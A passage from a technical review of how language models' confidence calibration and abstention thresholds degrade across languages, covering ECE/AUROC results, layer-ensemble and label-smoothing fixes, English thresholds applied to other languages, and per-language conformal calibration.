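In this study, the ranking also got worse in every model. The choice of languages probably explains part of the difference from the earlier study. Aya's AUROC was about 0.70 in French and Japanese but only about 0.60 in Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, none of which Xue and colleagues tested. Training on more languages seems to narrow the gap in calibration more than the gap in ranking. Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had a much smaller ECE gap than Qwen2.5, trained on 29, but its AUROC gap was slightly larger.

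The ECE averages include languages where accuracy is at or below chance, and Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration there. Mistral scored below the 25% expected from guessing in seven of the 14 languages other than English. It got only 0.1% right in Bengali, probably because of how the test extracted the model's answers. Without those seven languages, Mistral's average ECE outside English falls from 34.2% to 25.8%, less than two points above English, and its AUROC gap halves to 0.05. Llama's ECE gap remains large after the same check.

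At least one of Llama's figures also looks wrong. In Chinese its mean confidence was 23.2% and its accuracy 23.1%, yet its reported ECE was 41.9%. The mean confidence on right answers and on wrong answers implies that the average distance between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) was about 36%. ECE as usually defined can't exceed that, because grouping answers into bins can't increase the distance. Perhaps the calculation gave nearly empty bins as much weight as full ones, an error that wouldn't affect AUROC, which doesn't use bins. The MMMLU averages are therefore stronger evidence that calibration gets worse than they are of the size of the change.

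ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which matters to a deployer. Outside English, Llama was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%. A cut-off at 0.5 would have withheld 26% of its correct answers in English and 79% in the other languages. Aya was overconfident in every language, with a mean confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%, so the same cut-off would have released many wrong answers. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* directly measures the loss from using English thresholds in other languages.

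### Well calibrated and no use for abstention

On Belebele, some of Llama's lowest calibration errors were in languages it barely understood:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 4.0% | 0.88 |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 8.1% | 0.75 |
| Japanese | 66.5% | 29.9% | 0.73 |
| Somali | 35.2% | 3.9% | 0.59 |
| Amharic | 34.8% | 5.0% | 0.63 |
| Oromo | 31.8% | 2.4% | 0.53 |

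The model answered about a third of the Oromo questions correctly and gave nearly all of them a confidence of about a third, so its confidence was almost no help in deciding which answers to withhold. Because its confidence matched its average accuracy, Oromo still had a better expected calibration error (ECE) than English or Japanese. ECE can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to decide where a system is safe to deploy.

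The full results suggest that "collapse" is the right word for what happens in some languages other than English. It is too strong for 75 of the 121 non-English variants, which had an AUROC of at least 0.70, although nearly all of these were well below the 0.88 for English. Another 33 had an AUROC below 0.65, and in these the model never got more than 42% of the questions right. ECE was below 7% in 31 of the 33, compared with an average of 10.9% over all variants. (Four more variants, including Burmese and Georgian, had accuracies of 4% or less, which again points to a fault in reading the answers.) With 400 questions per variant, individual AUROC values are uncertain by several points, but the two groups are far enough apart for the pattern to be real.

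The script can matter as much as the language. Standard Arabic appears twice in the results, presumably once in Arabic script and once in Latin letters. Llama answered 79.5% of one version correctly and 29.8% of the other, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.56 respectively. A threshold set on Arabic script would work poorly for people who type Arabic in Latin letters.

### Reading confidence from an earlier layer

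A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the model's output step to every layer and recorded the probability each assigned to the final answer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers before the last, starting at about layer 24 of 32 in Llama, and then got worse.

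They suggest that these late-intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and that the final layers adapt it to output shaped mostly by English training. This explanation fits other research on how models process languages, but they did not test it by changing the training or the layers. Aya shows the same pattern although its developers trained it for many languages, so an emphasis on English in the last stages of training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

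For each language, the Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE) finds the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer and averages their probabilities. It doesn't change the model's answer and adds negligible computation.

| Model and test | ECE, last layer | ECE, LACE | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMMLU | 22.4% | 6.0% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Belebele | 17.7% | 7.1% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
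| Llama 3.1 70B, MMMLU | 23.5% | 6.1% | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Aya Expanse, MMMLU | 24.4% | 11.4% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Aya Expanse, Belebele | 15.7% | 10.2% | 0.73 | 0.70 |

For the smaller Llama model, LACE removed most of the calibration error and recovered roughly half of the loss in ranking on MMMLU, which would help an abstention system. For Aya, the ranking stayed the same or got slightly worse, so LACE would improve the reported confidence without helping to decide which answers to withhold.

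LACE also needs labeled examples, so it does not help a deployer who has none in the target language. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 per language. With 500, the method chose nearly the same layers, but with 100, the overlap was only about half. A thousand labels are also enough to set a separate conformal threshold for the language. A deployer who wants to use both LACE and a separate threshold has to split the labels, because examples used to choose the layers are no longer exchangeable with new questions.

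A simpler version uses one set of layers for all languages. On MMMLU it gave Llama an AUROC of 0.74, no worse than LACE. It might therefore help in a language with no labels, but it was tested only on languages that were also used to choose the layers.

### Instruction tuning and label smoothing

Instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions using example requests and replies, mostly in English or other high-resource languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three small open models on such data and tested them on parallel exam questions from two benchmarks, one with 29 languages and the other with 42. In low-resource languages, the models' confidence rose while their accuracy improved little or not at all.

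The largest effects were in Gemma 2 2B. The table shows its results on the 42-language benchmark before and after tuning on the OpenHermes instruction set.

| Language | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | ECE, before | ECE, after | ECE, after tuning with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.1% | 52.9% | 3.2% | 31.1% | 4.5% |
| German | 36.7% | 44.1% | 4.4% | 30.9% | 4.8% |
| Bengali | 30.1% | 33.2% | 6.9% | 37.3% | 4.6% |
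| Amharic | 26.8% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 18.7% | 8.3% |

Tuning damaged calibration about as much in English as in Bengali, and least in Amharic, so the harm is not specific to low-resource languages. However, those languages miss the gain in accuracy that English gets from tuning. The damage was much smaller in the bigger models. Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.3% to 7.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.1% to 5.3% for Mistral 7B.

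Label smoothing prevents most of this overconfidence. In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for every other token. The loss keeps falling as the model's probability for the correct token approaches 1, so training pushes confidence up even when the model already picks the right token. With smoothing of 0.1, a tenth of the target probability is spread evenly over all tokens. The ideal probability for the correct token is then slightly above 0.9, and anything higher increases the loss. Huang and colleagues show that this works roughly as a penalty on the gap between the highest logit and the others. They applied label smoothing only to the instruction data, but calibration also improved in other languages, probably because all languages share an output layer.

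Label smoothing does not always improve calibration. When Mistral was tuned on another instruction dataset, Alpaca, smoothing of 0.1 raised expected calibration error (ECE) in Amharic from 14.4% to 20.4%, and smoothing of 0.2 raised it to 32.1%.

Huang and colleagues do not report AUROC, so their results leave open whether smoothing helps to choose which answers to withhold. If smoothing lowers all confidences in much the same way, a threshold set afterwards from labels would accept the same answers as before. Instruction tuning may even help a system that sets its threshold this way. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that tuning generally made token probabilities worse calibrated but better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. It is risky to keep a threshold from before the tuning, or to treat the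 tuned model's confidence as the probability of being right.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Users of many commercial models can't see token probabilities and have to ask for a confidence instead. Terranova and colleagues compared these options in 23 variants of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 exam questions in each of seven high-resource languages. They measured:

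- the probability of the chosen option letter;
- the agreement among ten sampled answers;
- a hedging phrase, such as "possibly", converted into a range of probabilities;
- a percentage stated by the model.

To convert hedging phrases into numbers, the researchers asked native speakers how likely a model seemed to think its answer was to be correct, then matched each new phrase to the most similar rated phrases. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by sampling, hedging phrases and stated percentages, in that order. Stated percentages tended to be multiples of five, which limits their use for abstention because a score with few distinct values allows few thresholds.

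The order of the confidence measures changed in free text, when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and tested five models on 500 questions per language. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 54%, compared with 49% for hedging phrases. AUROC was 0.55 for token probabilities and 0.56 for hedging phrases, so neither was much better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The advantage of hedging phrases in this test is too small to build an abstention rule on.

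Token probabilities do badly here because they partly measure how predictable the wording is. A fluent wrong answer can consist almost entirely of likely words. Zhou and colleagues' results on MGSM, a set of maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved step by step, show how misleading this can be across languages. Accuracy plus ECE gives the highest mean confidence the model can have had, and equals the mean confidence if the model was overconfident throughout:

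| | English | French | Thai | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6% | 44.8% | 36.4% | 14.0% |
| Accuracy plus ECE, token probabilities | 84.5% | 84.9% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy plus ECE, stated confidence | 78.4% | 69.2% | 65.2% | 44.4% |

Confidence based on token probabilities apparently stayed at about 85% while accuracy fell from 66% in English to 14% in Bengali. A threshold set on this confidence in English would probably let through about as many answers in Bengali, though far fewer would be correct. Stated confidence did fall, but by less than accuracy. The evidence is limited to one model and 250 problems per language, but it suggests that the gap between languages can be much more dangerous in free text than in multiple choice.

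### How readers respond to confident wording

Instead of abstaining, a system can show a doubtful answer with a hedge and let the reader decide whether to trust it. This works only if the model hedges on the answers that are likely to be wrong and readers heed the hedges. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested both conditions in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to express certainty or doubt while answering translated exam questions. In a separate experiment, 45 bilingual speakers per language saw hard geography questions with the opening words of a model's reply, both in English and in their other language. For each question, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

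| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, error rate when it expressed certainty | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, error rate when it expressed certainty | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Readers who relied on expressions of certainty | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |

The small Llama model's expressions of certainty were nearly useless for predicting whether its answers were correct. In German, it was wrong on 77% of all questions and on 77% of those where it said it was certain. GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were more informative, but in every language at least one in nine of its confident answers was wrong.

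GPT-4o's hedging followed the norms of each language, with weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese replies. The same readers relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Where hedging is normal politeness, readers may not take it as a warning. Rathi and colleagues multiply error by reliance to estimate the chance that a reader accepts a wrong answer stated with certainty, and get 7.5% for GPT-4o in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the error data come from exam questions and the reliance data from geography trivia. The study included no low-resource languages, so the effect of hedging on readers of Amharic or Somali is unknown. Withholding the answer avoids this problem because its effect doesn't depend on how readers interpret a phrase.

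### What these studies can't show

Almost all of these tests are translated from English. A bad translation can make the model look worse than it is, while one that stays close to English can make it look better. Some of the English originals have also been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. These effects bias scores in different directions, and none of the studies separates them.

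Lower accuracy is another complication, because it tends to raise ECE by itself. Terranova and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and still found a clear effect of language on ECE, but a weaker one on AUROC. Their seven languages were all high-resource, so the result provides little evidence about languages in which the model is close to guessing.

Most of the models were also small and open. Terranova and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, but Llama 3.1 70B had about the same ECE on MMMLU as the 8B version. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were the only commercial models, and both are now old. The best models of 2026 may do much better, particularly in languages with plenty of text.

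None of these studies tests a guarantee, which would require choosing a threshold on one set of questions and counting the errors on another. A high ECE can't replace this test, because ECE concerns the option the model picks, while set coverage depends on the probability of the correct option. A model that is merely unsure in a new language can have a high ECE without losing any set coverage.

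## A controlled comparison: English thresholds applied to other languages

An early study of abstention on unfamiliar data, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), used only English. It tested a reading-comprehension model on an even mix of questions from familiar and unfamiliar datasets and found that the model was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. As a result, the model could answer only 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 56% with a separately trained error predictor.

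In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, published in November 2026, Mingzhe Du and colleagues changed the language instead. They studied decision models, language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a fixed-choice request, such as which tool to use or whether a prompt is harmful. Other software acts on the answer if its probability is above a threshold, often with nobody checking. They tested 25 of the top 27 open-weight models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters. Thirteen build on Google's Gemma 4, eight on Qwen3.8 and two on Qwen3.5, and two combine a Gemma-based model with a Qwen-based one.

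### The same questions in 14 languages

The comparison uses 25,626 parallel items, 1,880 in English and the rest in 13 other languages. Parallel items have the same content and normally the same answer key, so any difference in results between languages must come from the model's handling of the language or from the translation. People translated or wrote 64% of the non-English items, the datasets' creators machine-translated 15%, and Du and colleagues translated the remaining 21% with GPT-6 Astra.

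The table gives averages over the 25 models for some of the languages. The changes are in percentage points relative to English on the same items. The last column shows the answer rate when each language has its own threshold, set for 95% accuracy.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold | Answer rate at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 95.0% | 85% |
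| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% | 79% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 80% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% | 72% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 72% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 67% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 62% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% | 73% |

Every model lost accuracy in every language other than English. Confidence fell about half as far on average, so overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. In English, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 0.4 points. The drops in confidence and accuracy were closest in Malay, where confidence fell almost as far as accuracy.

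### What happened to the threshold

For each model, the team found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct, then applied it unchanged to the other languages. The accuracy of accepted answers fell to 92.6% on average and to 90.0% in Tamil.

The threshold made the models more cautious in Tamil, and the answer rate fell from about 85% in English to 80%. But the share of answers that were wrong (selective error) doubled from 5% to 10%, and error over all traffic rose from about 4% to 8%. Overfitting to the English items does not explain the higher error. When the researchers set the threshold on half of the items and tested it on the other half, accuracy was 94.9% in English and 89.9% in Tamil.

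These thresholds had no safety margin, but adding the margin needed for a formal guarantee would not have offset the rise in error in the other languages. About 1,600 English answers passed the threshold. With that many, the Clopper–Pearson limit certifies a selective error of at most 5%, at 95% confidence, if the observed error is at most about 4.1%. This margin of 0.9 points would probably not offset even the 1.4-point rise in German. It accounts for sampling error in the English data, which is a much smaller problem here than the change of language.

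*XDecideBench* provides an independent check using a different panel of models, most of them commercial. Thresholds set in English for 5% error kept six models at or near that level on English XNLI, the inference task described earlier. With the same thresholds, error rates in German and French were 7.8% to 12.4%. The study also tested split conformal prediction with an English threshold and a 90% target. Set coverage for the six models met the target in English, at 90–92%, but fell to 80–83% in languages with plenty of text on the web and 65–76% in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. The effect also depends on the task. On intent classification, English thresholds mostly made models answer less often rather than less accurately, and *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* reports a similar pattern in three commercial interfaces.

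### Why a higher cut-off is only a partial repair

The models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil than in English. AUROC fell from 0.895 on the English versions of the items to 0.853 on the Tamil ones, and from 0.889 to 0.867 on average over all 13 languages. If the models had only been overconfident in Tamil by the same amount on every answer, AUROC would not have changed, and a higher cut-off would have corrected the problem.

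A stricter threshold then rejects more correct answers for each mistake it removes. Restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil reduced the answer rate to 60%, so the share of questions left for a person rose from 15% to 40%. Lower accuracy accounts for part of this, because there are more wrong answers to remove. A rough calculation, assuming bell-shaped distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers, suggests that the lower accuracy alone would have reduced the answer rate to about 68%, and the poorer ranking would explain the rest of the drop.

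Finding the stricter threshold takes labelled examples in the language. With 50, 200 and 500 labels per language, accuracy on the remaining items averaged 93.7%, 94.7% and 94.9%. The Tamil figures were slightly lower, at 93.4%, 94.5% and 94.8%. Small samples fall short of 95% because the lowest threshold that seems to reach it often does so by luck. Two hundred labels restore most of the lost accuracy and take modest effort to collect, at least where a fluent speaker is available to write or check them.

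However, these are averages over 200 random draws of the labels, and a guarantee for the one draw a deployer has requires stronger evidence. Certifying a selective error of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 accepted answers with no mistakes, so 50 labels are too few. With 500 Tamil labels and 300 accepted answers, at most eight answers (2.7%) may be wrong. The certified threshold would therefore have to be stricter than the one that gave the 60% answer rate, and the system would answer even fewer questions. Conformal per-language thresholds use the same kind of labels to guarantee set coverage instead.

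### Temperature scaling

The researchers also tried to correct the confidences themselves with temperature scaling, using either one temperature fitted on 500 English items or a separate temperature for each language. The table shows the average ECE in the 13 non-English languages.

| Models | No scaling | English temperature | Own temperature, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (13 models) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
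| Qwen3.8 (8) | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (2) | 4.8% | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| Combined models (2) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| All 25 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 2.9% |

The English temperature hardly helped on average, but that average is dominated by the two Qwen3.5 models, whose calibration got worse with every temperature. For the 21 models built on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, the English temperature achieved more than half of the improvement that 500 local labels did. It also beat a temperature fitted on 50 local labels, which lowered the ECE of both groups only to 3.7%. A deployer without local labels can't tell whether the English temperature will help or harm a given model, although the model's behaviour in other labelled languages might be some indication.

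The English temperature also overcorrected in other languages, where the models went from 2.7 points overconfident without scaling to 2.1 points underconfident. For a system with a fixed cut-off, such as 0.9, underconfidence is the safer mistake because it usually leads to fewer answers rather than more errors. But temperature scaling barely changes how answers rank by confidence, so it can't restore the answer rate lost in Tamil.

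### The base model matters more than the ranking

Language accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy loss across the 325 combinations. The base model accounted for 34%, mostly because some base models are weak in particular languages. Differences between models with the same base accounted for only 3%.

This is clearest in Tamil, where all eight Qwen3.8 models lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points and the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7. No model's loss was close to the average of 7.8 points. The 90.0% accuracy above the English threshold probably also combines a mild failure and a severe one, since overconfidence grew by 5.3 points in the Qwen3.8 models and 1.5 in those based on Gemma 4. One developer's Qwen3.8 model lost 15.0 points in Tamil and its Gemma 4 model lost 3.0, although the leaderboard ranked the Qwen3.8 model higher.

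Before any fine-tuning for decisions, Qwen3.8 already lost 21.4 points in Tamil, Qwen3.5 lost 16.3 and Gemma 4 lost 3.9. Du and colleagues then ran 81 fine-tuning experiments to see how much of the loss training could remove. Replacing 2,000 of 24,000 English training items with Tamil ones reduced Qwen3.8's loss from 19.6 to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. None of their mixtures did much better. But the two published Qwen3.5 models lose only about 4.6 points in Tamil, so better training can evidently remove most of a weak base model's loss, though their developers have not disclosed how they did it.

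Fine-tuning improved the model's confidence estimates more than its accuracy. Untuned Gemma 4 was about as confident in other languages as in English, although its accuracy was 2.8 points lower. After training on items in 13 languages, the accuracy loss was almost unchanged, but confidence dropped more in line with it, and the increase in overconfidence from English to other languages shrank from 3.0 points to 1.1. This helps with abstention even though the model still makes as many mistakes. Label smoothing, which had reduced overconfidence in Huang and colleagues' experiments, brought no further improvement here.

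Someone choosing a model for a low-resource language could detect a weakness like Qwen3.8's with a few hundred test questions in that language, but not from the English leaderboard. The results come from three base families of moderate size, so they can't show how the largest commercial models behave.

### Some tasks transfer and others do not

The loss also depends on what the model has to decide. These figures are again changes relative to English, averaged over models and languages:

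| Task | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between two sentences (XNLI) | −9.8 | −4.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | −8.3 | −4.1 |
| Toxicity | −6.1 | −1.3 |
| Intent of a request (MASSIVE) | −5.5 | −3.1 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | −4.7 | −3.0 |
| Maths problems (MGSM) | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Topic of a text (SIB-200) | −0.1 | 0.0 |

A model may need only a few familiar words to recognise a text's topic, but it must understand a whole sentence to judge what the sentence implies. An English threshold may therefore be adequate when a model sorts messages by topic but unsafe when the same model checks whether a claim follows from a document. A deployer can't validate a threshold on an easy task and reuse it on a harder one.

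### Safety classification and policy refusal

Decision models also serve as guards that block harmful requests, so the same experiment is relevant to policy refusal. On the safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average and confidence by only 1.3. The worst result was in Swahili, where accuracy fell by 15 points and overconfidence grew by 11.6. Most of this came from one dataset of toxic text, on which accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai.

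That dataset, *RTP-LX*, is a poor measure of the effect of language. To build it, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) asked translators to replace American references with local equivalents and had native speakers rate each version separately. *XDecideBench* compared the ratings across 37 locales and found that the toxicity label differed from the English one in 54% of cases. So a model that gave the same judgement in both languages would lose accuracy just because the human ratings differ. The same study found no English counterparts for the Swahili texts, so Swahili's 37-point loss may come from comparing different texts altogether. Without this dataset, Swahili's average loss across tasks would be roughly 5.5 points instead of 7.3.

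The datasets of harmful requests are better evidence. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on one and 3.5 on another, while confidence fell by 1.5 points on each. On a third, which covers five languages, both fell by about one point. Guards therefore seem to become less reliable outside English without a matching drop in confidence, but the effect is much smaller than the Swahili figure suggests. The accuracy figures also combine two errors, letting harmful requests through and blocking harmless ones. An operator needs to know how often each occurs before moving a cut-off, because lowering it catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

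The disagreement about labels is still a practical problem for operators. If Swahili speakers judge toxicity differently from English speakers, a guard that reproduces English judgements will be wrong by local standards, and translating English labels cannot correct its threshold.

### Translated tests can hide the problem

Measured losses depended heavily on how the items were translated. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on human translations or originals, by 5.3 on the dataset creators' machine translations and by 0.6 on GPT-6 Astra's translations. These groups contain different tasks and languages, so the researchers also compared translations of the same items. They took 100 items each from Belebele and XNLI and gave all 25 models the English original, the existing human translation and a new GPT-6 Astra translation of each item.

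| Items | English | Human translation | LLM translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, average of 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| XNLI, average of 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

The models did better on the LLM translation than on the human one in all 23 pairings of dataset and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Overconfidence also shrank, from 8.2 points to 2.4 on XNLI in Vietnamese. A team that checked its English threshold on LLM-translated questions would therefore see a much smaller problem than one that used human translations.

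Du and colleagues suggest that LLM translations stay close to the English and are easier for models than text written by a person. If so, LLM-translated tests understate the loss, and so do the study's own averages, which include such tests.

Errors in the human translations are another possible explanation. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, had native speakers relabel 200 XNLI items in each of several languages. The new labels matched the original ones for 90.5% of the English items, but for only 66.5% of the human-translated Hindi items and 60% of the Urdu ones. With Google's machine translations, 80% of the labels matched in Hindi and 71% in Urdu. If a translation changes the relation between two sentences, the inherited label becomes wrong, and a model that classifies the Hindi pair correctly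 is marked wrong. Some of the 9.9 points that the models gained in Hindi on the LLM version of XNLI may therefore come from translations that fit the original labels better.

This can't be the full explanation, because the 25 models matched the inherited labels on 78% of the human-translated Hindi items, more often than the native speakers did. Either the annotators made mistakes of their own, or the models had seen this old public test during training. Machine-translated text also isn't always easier for a model. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied tests machine-translated by DeepL into 20 European languages. They found that a translation error was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points, after controlling for whether the model had answered the English version correctly.

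If the LLM translations are too easy, an English threshold does worse in real use than the averages suggest. If the human translations contain wrong labels, some correct answers above the threshold were counted as errors, and the threshold does better than the averages suggest. No native speaker reviewed the GPT-6 Astra translations, and the researchers did not recheck the XNLI labels after translation, so their data can't show how much each effect contributes. Fluent speakers could settle this by answering both versions of the same few hundred items without seeing the answer key.

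## Controlled experiments: conformal thresholds calibrated in each language

The per-language thresholds that Du and colleagues set carried no guarantee, whereas conformal thresholds carry one by the Mondrian theorem. The theorem does not establish how much a pooled threshold's coverage varies across real languages, how many items people must handle once each language has its own threshold, or how far coverage can deviate from its target when labels are few. Most of the evidence on these points comes from Vangala and Navya's experiment on African languages.

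### A pooled threshold on African news and tweets

MasakhaNEWS contains news articles in 16 languages used in Africa, including English, and the task is to assign each article one of seven topics. AfriSenti contains tweets in 14 languages, each labeled with one of three sentiments. The classifier was not trained on two of these languages, Oromo and Tigrinya, because AfriSenti has no training data for them.

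Vangala and Navya used logistic regression on short character sequences and words instead of a language model. It trains in under four minutes on one processor core, and they had in mind a ministry or newsroom without specialised hardware. Accuracy averaged 87.6% on news and 62.9% on tweets. For each language, they merged the official development and test data and split the result at random into calibration and evaluation halves, repeating the split 30 times. They targeted 90% set coverage and used the one-option rule to decide which items went to a person.

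With a pooled threshold, overall coverage was 90.2% on news and 90.1% on tweets, but coverage varied widely between languages. The table shows some of the news results.

| Language | Set coverage, pooled threshold | Share passed to a person, own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| chiShona | 93.8% | under 5% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |

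On the tweets, seven of the twelve trained languages were more than two points below the target, while Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba were at about 93%. Per-language thresholds brought every news language to between 89.1% and 91.0% and every trained tweet language to between 90.0% and 91.0%, without retraining.

The gap depends partly on the model, although Vangala and Navya attribute it only to the calibration step. A pooled threshold covers languages unevenly only if the model's scores differ between them, so a language model could show a larger or smaller gap than this classifier did. The guarantee still applies to language models, because the conformal step uses only the probabilities. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* repeats the comparison in 51 languages with commercial models.

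Equalizing coverage also lowers it in some languages. In Nigerian Pidgin, the share of articles whose set missed the correct topic rose from 3.6% to about 10%. A deployer can avoid this by using the stricter of the two thresholds in each language. This keeps the guarantee, since a stricter threshold only adds labels to the sets.

### Where the misses fall

Under the pooled threshold, the two untrained languages had set coverage of 77.5% and 81.2%, about the same as Somali news, but a smaller share of their tweets was labelled wrongly. Wrong labels made up about 19% of Somali news and about 6% of Oromo tweets, because the system labelled only 9.3% of the Oromo tweets. It labelled 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets, and 37.6% of those labels were correct, so wrong labels made up 10.5% of all Tigrinya tweets, just above the 10% limit.

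The difference lies in which sets missed the correct label. In Somali, more than four in five misses were in one-label sets, which the system released as answers, compared with at most a third in Oromo. The other misses were presumably in two-label sets, and those tweets went to a person, who could still label them correctly. A deployer therefore can't tell from a drop in set coverage how many wrong labels reach users, and has to count those separately.

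When each language had its own threshold, estimated from a few hundred labelled examples, coverage returned to 90% in both, but the system passed 96.8% of Oromo tweets and 95.0% of Tigrinya tweets to people. It released so few labels that the limit on overall error is no longer meaningful. The labelled examples were still worth having, because the deployer can learn from them that this classifier is no use for Oromo.

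### The cost in unanswered items

For Somali, the classifier was useful but needed much more human help. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 Somali articles. Under the pooled threshold, people read 95 of them and the system mislabels about 186. With a Somali threshold, people read 429 and the system mislabels about 32, since 94.4% of its labels are correct. People read about two extra articles for each wrong label avoided, which seems worthwhile if the labels matter at all.

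The system was also more cautious than either error limit required. Wrong labels were about 3% of Somali traffic, well under 10%, because most of the remaining misses occurred in sets with several labels or none. Selective error was 5.6%. A newsroom that accepts 10% selective error could probably use a looser threshold and read fewer articles, but it would need a procedure that certifies selective error directly.

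The share of inputs passed to people depends on the task as much as on the language. The system passed on fewer than 5% of Amharic news articles but 84.7% of Amharic tweets. This kind of classifier finds topic words easily but has more trouble with sentiment. Across languages, the share passed on tended to fall as the classifier's accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.70 on news and −0.97 on tweets. Within a single task, a team can therefore use accuracy alone to rank its languages by how much will likely be passed to people.

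Across all languages, using a separate threshold for each raised the share of news sent for human review from 6.6% to 10.1%. For tweets, the share fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.4%, because the languages that the pooled threshold had over-covered now needed less review.

### How many labels a language needs

Coverage varies by chance from one calibration set to another, as described earlier for 19 labelled examples. For n examples, Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage as Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. Ignoring the rounding, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so using four times as many labelled examples roughly halves the standard deviation.

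The middle columns of this table follow from the Beta distribution at a 90% target. The last column gives the standard deviation that Vangala and Navya measured.

| Labels | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Chance of coverage below 80% | Standard deviation in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 points | 18% | 7% | 6 points |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% | 2% | not stated |
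| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% | 0.2% | about 3 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% | under 0.1% | 2 points |

Theory and experiment agree closely, including on the mean, which with 20 labels is 90.5% by the formula and 90.4% in the experiment. A calibration set of 20 therefore meets the guarantee on average, but about one deployer in six would fall below 85% without knowing it.

Small calibration sets also create more human work. With 20 labels per language, the system passed 17.5% of news articles to people, compared with 10.9% when it used the whole calibration half. Prediction sets grow quickly as coverage approaches 100%, so thresholds that are too strict by chance probably add more abstentions than overly loose ones remove.

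Vangala and Navya conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough. That is reasonable for a single language, but somewhat optimistic for a system that serves many. If 16 languages each have 100 labels and the calibration samples are independent, the chance that at least one language has true coverage below 85% is about 60%. With 200 labels each, it is still 21%. To be 95% sure that all 16 are above 85%, a deployer needs 300 to 400 labels per language or a coverage target above 90%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives a criterion for finding the smallest calibration set that keeps coverage within a chosen margin with a chosen probability.

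Even 400 labels per language is small compared with the number needed to train a classifier. Someone who reads the language could label 400 tweets in a day or two.

### When calibration data and traffic differ

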